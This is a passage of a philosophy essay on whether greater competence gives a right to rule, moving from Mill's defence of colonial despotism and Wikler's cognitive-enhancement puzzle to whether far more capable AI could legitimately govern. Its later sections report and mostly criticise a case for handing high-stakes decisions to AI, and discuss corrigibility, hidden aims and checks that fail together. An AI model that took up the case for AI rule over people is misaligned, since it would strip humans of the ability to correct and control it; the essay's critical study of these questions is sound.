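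Ypi claims only that improving people's lives doesn't erase the wrong of imposing a government on them. She allows that a large enough improvement might offset that wrong, and she doesn't try to settle when outsiders may intervene against a tyrant. Her claim is still enough to block Mill's inference, because he thought a despotism that succeeded in improving its subjects was as legitimate as any other government.

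#### Sweden takes over Canada

In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini (2015) doubts that the wrong Ypi describes exists. She imagines Sweden peacefully taking over Canada without asking anyone. Canadians keep their civil liberties and social services and vote in the enlarged state on the same terms as Swedes. Many people feel that Sweden has still done something wrong, and Ypi's theory is meant to explain why.

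Valentini argues that the explanation fails whether it appeals to the consent of individuals or of groups. If a government wrongs every individual who hasn't consented to it, then it wrongs the reckless driver who would never have agreed to a speed limit, and the present governments of Spain and the Netherlands are wrongful in the same way as their old empires. If the group's consent is what matters, then a dictatorship could make its own removal wrongful by refusing to agree to it, even when its subjects would welcome the change. Valentini rejects this because she thinks groups matter morally only through what they do for their members.

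One could say that only a reasonably just society is entitled to refuse. Valentini thinks this might explain the Canadian case, perhaps because people have an interest in living under institutions they regard as their own creation. But she adds that many colonized societies were probably not reasonably just, and neither were their colonizers. She concludes that colonialism was abhorrent for countless reasons, but that no special procedural wrong was common to all of it.

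These are serious objections to Ypi's claim that colonialism is always wrong in one distinctive way, but they give much less support to Mill. The Canadians in the example have equal votes, so Swedes who were better at governing would get no extra power, whereas Mill offered Indians a despotism. Valentini agrees that colonial governments wronged people by denying them equal status, and says that any domestic government that does the same commits the same wrong. Her argument might permit a competent neighbour to overthrow an unjust regime, but it doesn't permit the neighbour to go on ruling the people it has freed as inferiors because it is more competent.

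Rejecting the inference therefore requires the idea that people are entitled to equal standing in their own government, but not the rest of Ypi's theory. Arneson, who judges political power only by its results, could reject that idea and say that a colonial government would have been justified if it had produced better results than any alternative. His objection to British rule would then be based on the deaths and the profits.

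### The rule against waiting until people are ready

On 14 December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly rejected the argument from unreadiness as a matter of principle. It passed Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. The sponsors were 43 African and Asian countries, many of them former colonies. The *Declaration* states that all peoples have a right to self-determination and that a lack of political, economic, social or educational readiness should never be a "pretext" for delaying their independence.

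The word "pretext" suggests distrust of the rulers. Colonial powers had spent a century deciding for themselves whether their subjects were ready, and a rule that allowed delay in cases of real unreadiness would have encouraged them to keep finding it. That alone justifies a firm rule, even if some territories really were short of trained administrators. But the Assembly also called the subjection of peoples to alien domination a denial of fundamental human rights, and it made no exception for competent rulers. On that reading, the rule would apply even when an empire truthfully said its subjects were unready.

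The two readings lead to different conclusions only for a ruler unlike any that India had. Such a ruler would know the state of the harvest in every district and how much food a labourer needed. It would have no budget to protect, no promotion to hope for and no settlers to please. Mill made much the same claims about the Company, so the ruler's subjects would need some way to check them. If the claims were true, nobody could accuse this ruler of ignorance or self-interest, and the evidence of 1877 would not count against it. Its subjects could still object that they had no equal part in setting the terms on which they lived, and the ruler's greater knowledge would not answer that objection.

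## Whether competence is a threshold or a matter of degree

Mill opposed coercing people for their own good but made an exception for children, which he extended to colonised peoples by comparing them to children. Almost everyone now rejects the comparison but keeps the exception for children. A mother may make her four-year-old take medicine, but a pharmacologist has no such right over her neighbour, even if she understands his medicine far better than he does. This suggests that superior ability is not what gives the mother her authority.

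Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, suggests that interference can be justified when a person's competence is low and someone else would avoid sufficiently serious mistakes by taking over. Above some level of competence, on his view, a difference in ability doesn't justify interference, however much better the other person would do. The child is below that level and the neighbour is above it. This view describes what most people believe, but it doesn't explain why there should be such a level.

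In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro distinguishes two explanations of adults' authority over children. According to the *proficiency argument*, children are subject to adults because they can't make good choices. According to the *attributability argument*, which she prefers, they can't yet make choices, good or bad, that are fully their own. The proficiency argument supports the pharmacologist's case, since her neighbour may also choose badly, but the attributability argument doesn't, because his refusal is already his own even if she is cleverer. But owning one's choices also seems to develop gradually, and a mind that could foresee every consequence might think that ordinary adults act mostly on impulse.

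### Wikler's puzzle

The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what would happen if such minds existed, in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). The chapter extends his earlier work on people with mild cognitive disabilities. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have never had equal mental abilities. The equal civil status of competent adults is a moral rule and doesn't depend on their being equally intelligent.
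2. The rule has exceptions. Societies bar some adults with cognitive disabilities from voting or making certain financial decisions, and sometimes restrict where they may go. Most people think that at least some of these restrictions are justified.
3. Suppose that drugs or genetic changes produce a large group of people who are as far above a typical adult in intelligence as the typical adult is above someone now considered incompetent.
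4. The enhanced people could then justify restricting everyone else for the same reason.

Wikler considers both a relative and a threshold account of competence, and finds that neither gives ordinary people a secure right to run their own lives in a society that enhanced people have built for themselves. He tentatively concludes that, in some circumstances at least, the enhanced might have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically. *Human Enhancement*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book containing his chapter, calls this conclusion depressing.

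### Three standards on one scale

Whether the argument works depends on what makes someone competent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical adult scores 100 on some measure of the ability to run a life, and an enhanced person scores 300. A *fixed threshold* might count everyone above 60 as competent. A *relative standard* might require half the majority's score. A *task-based threshold* requires whatever score people need to manage the ordinary business of their society, which might be 60 today but 180 if enhanced people redesigned everything to suit themselves.

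| Standard | Score needed today | Once most people score 300 | After they rebuild society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Relative standard | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Task-based threshold | 60 | 60 | 180 |

The relative standard gives Wikler's conclusion immediately, but it has strange results. Suppose a town has 101 people, 50 of them enhanced. The unenhanced majority scores 100, so the required score is half that, or 50. If one more person is enhanced, the majority scores 300 and the required score rises to 150. Fifty people then lose control of their money and medical care, although they are as capable as before and have the same bills to pay. If a later majority scored 700, the required score would be 350, and anyone scoring 300 would need a guardian too. The standard also requires measuring how many times more intelligent one person is than another, which nobody can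 do. Intelligence tests rank people, but a person with an IQ of 120 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 60, so "half the majority's level" has no clear meaning.

Relative competence matters when people compete, and someone might defend the relative standard on that ground. An adult who scores 100 will do badly when she bargains over a house with someone who scores 300. Her disadvantage is a reason to protect her from unfair contracts, as the law already does for bank customers, but it doesn't require anyone to take charge of the rest of her life.

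The fixed threshold protects the typical adult in every column. Some abilities seem to have such a threshold. Once a man is strong enough to carry his suitcase, extra strength doesn't make him any more able to carry it. Choosing a pension is different, because greater intelligence keeps reducing mistakes well past the point at which someone can manage at all. A defender of the fixed threshold therefore has to say that people who score above 60 are entitled to make their own mistakes, which is a moral claim that no test of ability could establish.

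In 2023 the philosopher Gentzel answered Wikler with what he called the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". He argued that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. If liberals permit interference because of what a person can't do, the arrival of more capable people doesn't justify interfering with anyone else. This is a good answer to the relative standard. But Wikler could agree that only incompetence permits interference and then ask what happens if ordinary adults become incompetent.

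### A world built for other people

Ordinary adults could become incompetent in this way under a task-based threshold, like the standard English law already uses. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the test is whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and communicate a choice. Fewer people will pass as the information gets harder to understand. The Act also requires that the inability come from an impairment of the mind or brain, but that would protect ordinary adults only until the majority came to regard an unenhanced brain as impaired. Roberts (2018) proposes in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* that people earn rights against interference by showing competence, and that riskier decisions demand more of it. The required level of competence would then also rise if the new society made everyday mistakes more harmful.

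A woman who scores 100 might want to rent a flat in the rebuilt society. The lease has nine hundred clauses, some of which alter her health insurance, and misreading one could cost her ten years' income. Her enhanced neighbours read such leases easily. A guardian who signed for her would protect her from harm. Under the relative standard, she could reply that nothing in her own life had changed, but here her circumstances have changed, and she may well be unable to cope with them.

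A person who can no longer manage in her society can still point out who changed it. If a landlord replaces the stairs with a rope ladder, a tenant who can't climb it needs help to reach her flat, but the landlord may not use her difficulty as a reason to decide when she goes out. People who design a society around their own abilities seem to owe something to those who can no longer manage in it.

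It is harder to say how much the enhanced owe ordinary people. In Wikler's example, someone with a mild cognitive disability may do well on a farm and be lost in New York, yet few people think New Yorkers should have kept their city as simple as a farm. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks ordinary people who insisted on self-determination might place an unfair burden on the more intelligent. He has a point if insisting means stopping others from building anything ordinary people can't understand. If the enhanced could halve cancer deaths with treatments only they understood, nobody else could reasonably ask them to do without those treatments.

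But the more capable people could use the treatments and still help others choose among them. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed. People who can write a nine-hundred-clause lease can presumably also write a two-page one that is nearly as good. The more capable they are, the less effort this help should take, so Wikler's worry about burdens may be weakest when the gap in ability is largest. However, some decisions may be too complex to describe accurately in two pages, and whoever writes the summary gains the kind of power over information that Goldman's critics worried about.

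Even where help fails, the woman needn't lose control of everything. The article *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title is now dated, criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom while keeping the protection they need. Someone might sign the woman's lease for her while she still decided where to live, whom to marry and whether to have an operation.

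#### People who turned enhancement down

The enhanced might reply that she could have joined them. DRZE's *Two-tier society* suggests that a liberal society wouldn't force anyone to take enhancing drugs, but if people who refused were excluded from some social positions, it might regard their exclusion as self-inflicted and therefore not unjust. *Two-tier society* compares them to people who refuse to use mobile phones.

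Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, describes how a society could divide in this way without excluding anyone. In his example, a decent liberal state offers safe and affordable genetic enhancement and leaves people free to decline it. Many do, because the science is complicated, they distrust the government and large companies, and they see nature as kind and technology as dangerous. He compares them to people who refused mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

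Some people without enhancement may have only themselves to blame, but parents would often make the decision before birth, so many adults who scored 100 would never have refused it. Nor would refusing enhancement give others a right to rule them. A man who refuses to learn to drive has to put up with the bus timetable, but his refusal doesn't entitle drivers to decide where he goes. If the majority made people choose between enhancement and a guardian, it would no longer be leaving them free to decline enhancement.

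### Whether the puzzle starts from a mistake

Many advocates of disability rights would reject Wikler's argument at its second step. They deny that low ability justifies the restrictions that societies now place on people with cognitive disabilities, so those restrictions give an enhanced majority no justified precedent to follow. The UN *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006) says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. In 2014 the committee that monitors the *Convention* told governments to replace guardianship with support that helps people make their own decisions.

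These advocates have good historical reason for suspicion. Institutions confined and sterilised people with intellectual disabilities, often claiming it was for their own good. Many of these people's supposed inabilities disappeared when someone explained the choice in plain words or gave them time to answer. On this scale, officials treated the task-based threshold as fixed when they could have lowered it by giving this help.

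The objection removes much of the puzzle, but probably not all of it. Some people can't express a preference about an operation even with every kind of help, and somebody has to decide. The committee says that others should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's interests. This gives the decision-maker less freedom than a guardian usually has, but someone else still makes the decision.

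The objection also suggests what ordinary adults could fairly demand from an enhanced majority. If the woman with the nine-hundred-clause lease has a claim to a version she can read, a man with Down's syndrome seems to have the same claim against her bank today. She can't consistently make her own claim while dismissing his as too expensive.

### Why everyone above the minimum might count equally

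Anyone who defends a fixed threshold must still explain why people who score 61 and 300 should be treated alike. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls held that people are owed equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. He called meeting this minimum a *range property* and illustrated the idea with a circle. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Likewise, people who have the two capacities to different degrees can all equally have the property of meeting the minimum.

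Rawls was explaining who is owed justice, not who may run their own life. He thought a capacity counts even if it hasn't developed yet, so a four-year-old is owed justice as much as her mother is. Since both meet his minimum, it can't explain why the mother may overrule the child. A defender of ordinary adults has to apply the idea of a range property to the abilities people need to make their own decisions.

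Critics object that any minimum score for competence is arbitrary. This isn't very damaging if it means only that nobody can prove the right figure is 60 rather than 58, since speed limits and voting ages are arbitrary in the same way and societies still need them. Arneson has raised a more serious version of the objection. If people can lose their freedom by scoring 59 instead of 61, it is hard to see why the much larger difference between 61 and 300 should count for nothing. Treating competence as a range property, which everyone within the range has equally, doesn't answer him, because scoring above 200 is also a range property. Enhanced people could choose that range and declare one another equal within it.

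In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), the philosopher Ian Carter tries to give a reason for treating competence as a threshold. He argues that respecting people as agents means treating them as opaque, which involves taking them at face value as people who meet the minimum and not measuring how well they reason. A clerk who graded how carefully each partner had thought about marriage before issuing a licence would insult them, even if the grades were accurate. Carter accepts that some assessment is necessary, such as teachers marking essays, and is mainly concerned with how a state treats its citizens.

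On this view, people above the minimum do differ in competence, but the state should refuse to act on those differences. Unlike Estlund, Carter can therefore object even to a ranking that nobody could reasonably doubt.

Carter's argument explains why an enhanced majority couldn't move the minimum to 200. The clerk's grading is insulting because the couple are agents with a dignity of their own to protect, and they would still be agents if cleverer people moved in next door. But the argument works less well in the rebuilt society. Carter has to let the state examine people's abilities enough to check that they meet the minimum, so officials there could say that they were only checking whether the woman could manage a lease. To answer them, she needs a separate argument about what the people who rebuilt society owe her.

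#### The minimum for a vote

The right to vote needs a separate justification, because the right to make one's own mistakes doesn't extend to ruling other people. Estlund points out that democrats already accept a minimum level of competence for voting, since they exclude children. He asks what justifies the usual minimum if it doesn't also justify a higher one. Mraz, in a doctoral dissertation at Central European University, argues that political equality requires equal voting power despite differences in competence above the threshold. That is the democratic position, but epistocrats ask where the threshold should be.

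Democrats might answer, Estlund notes, that even if low competence sometimes justifies interfering with people for their own good, it might take much more to justify ruling them without giving them an equal say. When voters pass a law that makes everyone wear a seat belt, they interfere with people, but nobody gains a power over others that those others lack. Rule by experts does create such a power. Estlund doesn't claim to have shown that such rule is harder to justify, and thinks that democrats who rely on equality still have to explain why it outweighs much better and more just decisions.

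In Wikler's case, people who lost their votes because they couldn't manage in the rebuilt society would also lose their say in how complicated it became. The enhanced could raise the required score by redesigning society, then exclude whoever fell below it. An enhanced majority could outvote the others anyway, but it would have to do so in public, and the others could still win allies within it.

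### Higher status without authority

Some philosophers think sufficiently enhanced beings might have a higher *moral status* than ordinary people. A being's moral status is the protection it is owed for its own sake. The higher its status, the more it takes to justify killing it, for example. Most people think humans have a higher status than mice.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines *supra-persons*, whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might justify killing an ordinary person, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. Supra-persons would then be above a second threshold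 of status, higher than the one that separates people from animals.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that someone who reasons better than we do would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. People already differ greatly in the abilities that make them persons, he says, and nobody thinks their status differs as a result. His view is close to Rawls's idea of a range property, which everyone within the range has equally. It faces a similar difficulty, because there might be another range that begins higher up. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that people who base moral status on respect are committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons.

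McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about improvements to abilities we already have. But enhancement might also produce new abilities, much as self-consciousness emerged from the simpler capacities of animals. He suggests that supra-persons might experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. He finds the belief that there is a single threshold, with ourselves just above it, "too congenial to be true", but admits that these speculations prove nothing. According to *Weak transhumanism*, the philosopher J. Gray has argued that radical enhancement could lower a being's moral status.

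If beings with higher moral status than ordinary people are possible, creating them might make it easier to justify sacrificing ordinary people. Nicholas Agar argues that creating them would therefore be wrong. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that such beings are possible but denies that creating them would be wrong. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that ordinary people might lose some of their protection from harm without the overall distribution of that protection becoming worse. That may answer a general objection to enhancement, but an ordinary person who lost protection would still have reason to mind.

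None of this gives supra-persons a right to rule. A mother may tell her four-year-old when to go to bed, even though killing the child would be no less wrong than killing the mother, so authority doesn't require higher status. Higher status doesn't confer authority either. Even if killing a supra-person were justified only when it saved 2,000 people, it wouldn't follow that supra-persons should set the speed limit.

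Higher status could still matter indirectly. Christiano and Kolodny object to unelected rulers on the ground that people are moral equals, and supra-persons could deny that this applies to them. That would weaken one objection to their rule, but they would still need a positive reason for having power, and Pettit's objection to living at another's mercy would remain. Higher status also would not always exempt someone from the authority of ordinary people, since an ordinary babysitter could send a supra-person's small child to bed even if the child shared its parents' status.

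## Whether AI that knows far more could have a right to rule

No supra-person is known to exist, but AI systems now do some intellectual work that every human who tried it had failed to do. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which Mowshowitz mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), is written in Lean, a language that lets a fairly simple program check every step against fixed rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scores 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

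### What people can check

If a program has checked an AI's mathematical proof, people who can't follow the proof still have an excellent reason to accept it. The program needn't be as capable as the AI that found the proof, and anyone can run the check again. People can therefore confirm that an AI knows better in mathematics without understanding how it knows, which largely solves Viehoff's problem of finding the expert.

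The method has limits even there. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. A system might prove that one vaccination plan would save more lives than any other in a particular model of an epidemic, but it couldn't prove that the model fits the real epidemic or that saving the most lives matters more than treating the sickest people first. A checked proof also gives people a reason to believe its conclusion, but it doesn't give them a duty to obey the system that produced it.

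Much political judgement is more like deciding what to research than like proving a theorem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals, already rated by experienced researchers, was better. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Random guessing would score 50 percent on average and would do at least as well as Fable 5 about one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

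The "right" answer in *TASTE* is only what the expert researchers preferred, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The results therefore don't show that AI has poor judgement. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time. Discussion, together with dropping the ratings they were less sure of, raised this to 68 percent, and leaving out close contests raised it to 77 percent. Readers on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had little chance to think.

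AI might do better on a test judged by results rather than experts' preferences. So far, experts also doubt AI's own research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with research that people later published, found that expert reviewers thought the AI proposals especially unlikely to succeed. AI companies also seem reluctant to let AI direct research. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment by the evaluator METR that found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets.

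People can settle some disputes about government by looking at results, but not others. Voters can see within a few years whether a central bank has kept inflation down, but they may wait decades to learn whether a school reform worked, and then disagree about what counts as success. An AI could therefore earn people's trust on some public questions long before others.

### The case for handing over

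In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, but doesn't propose putting any current system in charge. The essay opposes building AI that would permanently preserve today's human values, and favours systems that keep revising their values through moral reflection.

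One argument is that AI could be more virtuous than people. Human evolution wasn't directed at honesty or kindness, whereas developers can aim for those qualities directly. Bentham's Bulldog says that AI models already give more reasonable answers than most people on high-stakes questions, and that Claude, if it were coherent enough for the job, would generally make better decisions than most presidents. But reasonable answers are weak evidence of how the speaker would use power. Politicians' records, for example, often don't match their speeches. Developers may also try to make an AI kind and fail.

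The argument from intelligence is stronger. Future governments may have to contain weapons that small groups can build, or divide up resources in space without wasting most of them on competition. A far more intelligent system would probably see dangers that people had missed. This is a very good reason to ask its advice, and perhaps to give it particular jobs, but by itself it supports a right to rule only if we assume the authority tenet, which says that knowing better gives someone that right.

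*Speed* gives a better reason to let AI act without asking, because some threats may develop faster than any human can respond. People already accept automatic brakes that stop a train before the driver has understood the danger. But people decide in advance what the brakes are for, and the brakes don't control where the train goes. If almost every important decision came to need such speed, narrow arrangements like this would no longer be enough. People would then have to decide whether to slow events down or give up control, and the essay mostly assumes that slowing down would not work.

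#### Correcting moral mistakes

Bentham's Bulldog argues for AI that reflects by appealing to history. Nearly every past society did something that now looks monstrous, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. People may be making such a mistake now about the suffering of wild animals, and may later make one about *digital minds* (AI systems or simulated people that might be conscious).

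Bentham's Bulldog adds that small philosophical errors could have enormous consequences. According to *totalism*, the more total welfare a population contains, the better it is. According to a *critical-level* theory, adding a happy person makes things better only if that person's welfare is above a certain level. A universe full of lives barely worth living might be close to ideal according to totalism but worse than an empty universe according to a critical-level theory. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and Bentham's Bulldog expects a superintelligence to have a better chance of getting it right.

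That may be true, but it is hard to see how anyone would know. Suppose the system announced that totalism was correct and began filling distant galaxies with barely happy people. Either a brilliant philosopher or a system with subtly faulty values might do this, and we have no equivalent for ethics of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, to tell them apart.

Under the essay's proposal, AI would act like a parliament of moral theories if there are no moral facts to discover. If half of humanity would become totalists after careful reflection, totalism would get half of the seats. One reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that the necessary information about people's values doesn't exist. This reader had voted for Brexit and had since heard many explanations of why, all of them wrong. An AI could interview everyone, which would help, but the parliament would still represent what the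 AI predicted people would think after reflecting, and people would have no vote on whether the prediction was right.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if you would refuse a drink after learning it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now, and that people likewise have a reason to pursue whatever they would value if they were wiser. This is plausible, but having a reason to do something doesn't put you under the authority of whoever knows about that reason. A bystander who knows about the poison should warn you, and may perhaps knock the glass from your hand, but her knowledge doesn't give her the right to control what you eat and drink in general.

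Another of the essay's replies is that human values will change over the centuries whether or not AI takes over, so unfamiliar values aren't a special drawback of handing over power. That prediction is probably right, but people could still object to having the change imposed on them. English has changed beyond recognition in a thousand years, and its speakers would still have had grounds to object if a government ministry of expert linguists had replaced it.

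#### The conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to AI that met six conditions. There must be strong evidence that it is *aligned*, meaning that it has no hidden aims that conflict with those its developers intended. It must be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences and be intelligent enough for the decisions in question. It must also avoid *lock-in*, which means permanently fixing its present values. Finally, people must have tested it on less important work, such as running a company, and then spent a period consulting it on major decisions.

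These conditions make the proposal much more reasonable than its title suggests, but no current system meets them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none did the work to the standard expected of an employee. That result may soon be out of date. The more serious problem is that success at running a company shows little about how a system would treat people once nobody could stop it.

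The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. It also calls for an AI that sometimes holds moral views people don't. These two proposals are in tension, for the same reason that a very good judge might do badly on TASTE.

Bentham's Bulldog says that in 500 years "we'll either know if we've solved alignment or be dead". The remark is meant to show only that the alignment problem isn't an objection in principle. It doesn't much help anyone decide when to hand over power, because if the system turned out to be misaligned, people would be dead and couldn't try again.

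Several of the essay's readers worried more about who would control the AI. One argued that a state or company able to rewrite the system's values would capture every institution at once. The essay replies that an AI controlled by a corporation wouldn't count as virtuous, so the proposal doesn't cover it. But someone could rewrite a virtuous system after it had been given power. The essay's better answers are an international project to build the governing AI, or a rule that leading models from several companies must agree before any plan goes ahead. Agreement is reassuring only if the models' mistakes are independent, and models trained on much the same text may share many of them.

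### Who would lose their say

The obvious objection to handing power to such an AI is that it would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog first replies that an AI with better moral judgement would know whether self-government mattered and, if it did, would leave people free to govern themselves. But this lets the ruler judge whether it should rule. Mill similarly left the British to decide when India was ready for self-government. A wise AI might be far more honest about the answer, but the people concerned would still have no say in it.

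The essay next replies that almost all future minds may be digital, so refusing to share power with them would disenfranchise far more beings than sharing it would. If digital minds have interests, this is a serious argument, and Christiano's principle of public equality seems to support it. But it would give them votes because the laws affect them, so a foolish digital mind would have as good a claim as a wise one. It supports equal votes, and humans would keep theirs. Giving digital minds votes would also create a practical problem that human elections have never had, because anyone who owned enough computers could make a million copies of a loyal voter.

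Humans might then be a tiny minority. One reader wondered whether people would notice any difference between being ruled by one AI and voting in an electorate that was 99 percent digital. Someone replied that each person's influence is close to zero in any large democracy, so what matters is how well people are governed. Egalitarians would disagree, because a citizen with one vote among a billion can still see that nobody else's vote counts for more.

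Under a more attractive proposal, humans would keep the solar system and AI would decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies and might accept this. It answers much of the objection, because the AI would not be ruling people who wanted to live differently. Humans would still depend on the AI to keep the agreement, which on Pettit's view would leave them unfree even within the solar system.

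Bentham's Bulldog also thinks it plausible that democracy is valuable only for its results. The essay notes that few people object that children can't vote, and that nobody holds a referendum on which cancer drugs to develop. These examples give this view little support, because children are excluded for what they can't yet do, not because adults are so much cleverer, and a patient may refuse a drug however little she knows about its development. The essay also points out that citizens already hand power to elected representatives, but citizens can dismiss their representatives, whose right to the job comes from the election.

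The last reply is about the number of beings affected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If AI would treat those minds better than humans would, giving it power might benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a vote, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks that benefit would outweigh the loss.

Someone who accepts the estimates may find this argument hard to reject, and several critics of expert rule allow for it. Estlund doesn't claim that equality outweighs every improvement in decisions, and Ypi allows that a large enough benefit might offset the wrong of imposing a government. But numbers this large would justify almost anything that slightly raised the chance of a good outcome, including seizing power by force from people who had voted against handing it over. They would also justify keeping AI out of power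 if its rule were slightly more likely to go badly. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how reliably people can tell a good AI from a bad one.

### Governing people who can't follow the reasons

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this uncertainty extends to political theory. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which nobody had to state because it had always been true. Citizens may know less than officials, but they can follow an official's reasons if they make the effort.

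Rost examines a superintelligence with limited powers. It might, for example, settle one kind of international dispute while ordinary governments kept control of everything else. A constitution would let people override or dismiss it, and its authority would need regular renewal. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Rost then applies six tests to the arrangement, which is inadequate if it fails any one of them.

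| Test | What it asks | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Fails, though better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, though better technology might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
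| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where smaller or more local bodies can't? | Fails, though better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Fails, though better institutions might help |

#### Secret reasons and reasons nobody could follow

The result on legitimacy depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. A system is *opaque* if people lack access to its reasoning. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it when sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, although the developer kept its workings secret. The developer could have published them. In other cases, better tools for examining AI might reveal a system's reasoning.

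Reasoning is *incomprehensible* if people couldn't follow it even with full access to it. A determined reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but a superintelligence might reach its decisions by steps that no human could follow. Rost thinks we should expect this, because a system limited to reasoning people could follow would lose the advantage that made it worth appointing.

That last step seems too quick, because finding an answer is often much harder than seeing that it is a good one. A superintelligence might search through billions of possible water treaties in ways nobody could follow, then recommend one whose merits can be explained in two pages. The villages upstream get enough water in dry years, the villages downstream get compensation, and both can check the figures. Rost accepts that the verdict on legitimacy would change if the problem turned out to be only opacity. Some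 decisions probably have short justifications like this, but it is very unlikely that all of them do.

#### Checks that fail together

Under human government, the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination are largely independent. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its governors. Rost argues that a superintelligence would fail all three tests at once. Citizens would have to understand its reasons, overseers would have to evaluate its performance and opponents would have to challenge its decisions, all of which require people to be able to judge the system for themselves.

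Checks on a government miss far more abuses when they all rely on the same source. Suppose a government has three independent checks, and each misses one abuse in five. All three will miss only one abuse in 125. But if all three rely on the same committee, and the committee misses one abuse in five, the whole system will also miss one in five. A fourth check that relied on the committee would not help.

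This is Rost's most useful point, because people naturally respond to a dangerous ruler by adding more safeguards. Several independent AI systems might restore some of the lost protection by checking one another's work, and Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need them. People would then have to trust these systems, but they could at least notice when the systems disagreed.

Rost's claim that non-domination needs new theory is less convincing. Under Pettit's existing theory, even a friendly superintelligence would clearly dominate the people under it, as Sparrow concluded when he compared them to pets. A remedy is harder to find in Pettit's theory, because restructuring the ruler's office doesn't help when the ruler's power comes from its abilities.

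#### Whether the tests are rigged

Rost raises the objection that the choice of tests guaranteed this result. The tests come from democratic and republican theory, which already holds that citizens must be able to understand and challenge their rulers. A superintelligence would therefore fail the tests if it is by definition something people can't understand or challenge.

Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for human institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, while emergency powers do less well on corrigibility. But tests can distinguish among human institutions and still be unfair to AI, just as an exam in French can sort French pupils by ability and still fail every pupil who speaks only Korean. Rost also gives a better answer, which is to accept that the tests rest on particular commitments and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies in the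 proposed ruler or in the theory. Someone who thinks that only results matter can reject those commitments but still needs a way to find out the results, and Rost points out that a superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether the usual measures still tracked anything worth caring about.

### Good results and the right people

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that anyone who exercises power must meet three standards, only one of which concerns results. *Substantive justification* concerns what the power is for. *Procedural legitimacy* concerns how it operates, including whether people can learn the reasons for a decision and appeal against it. *Proper authority* concerns who holds it.

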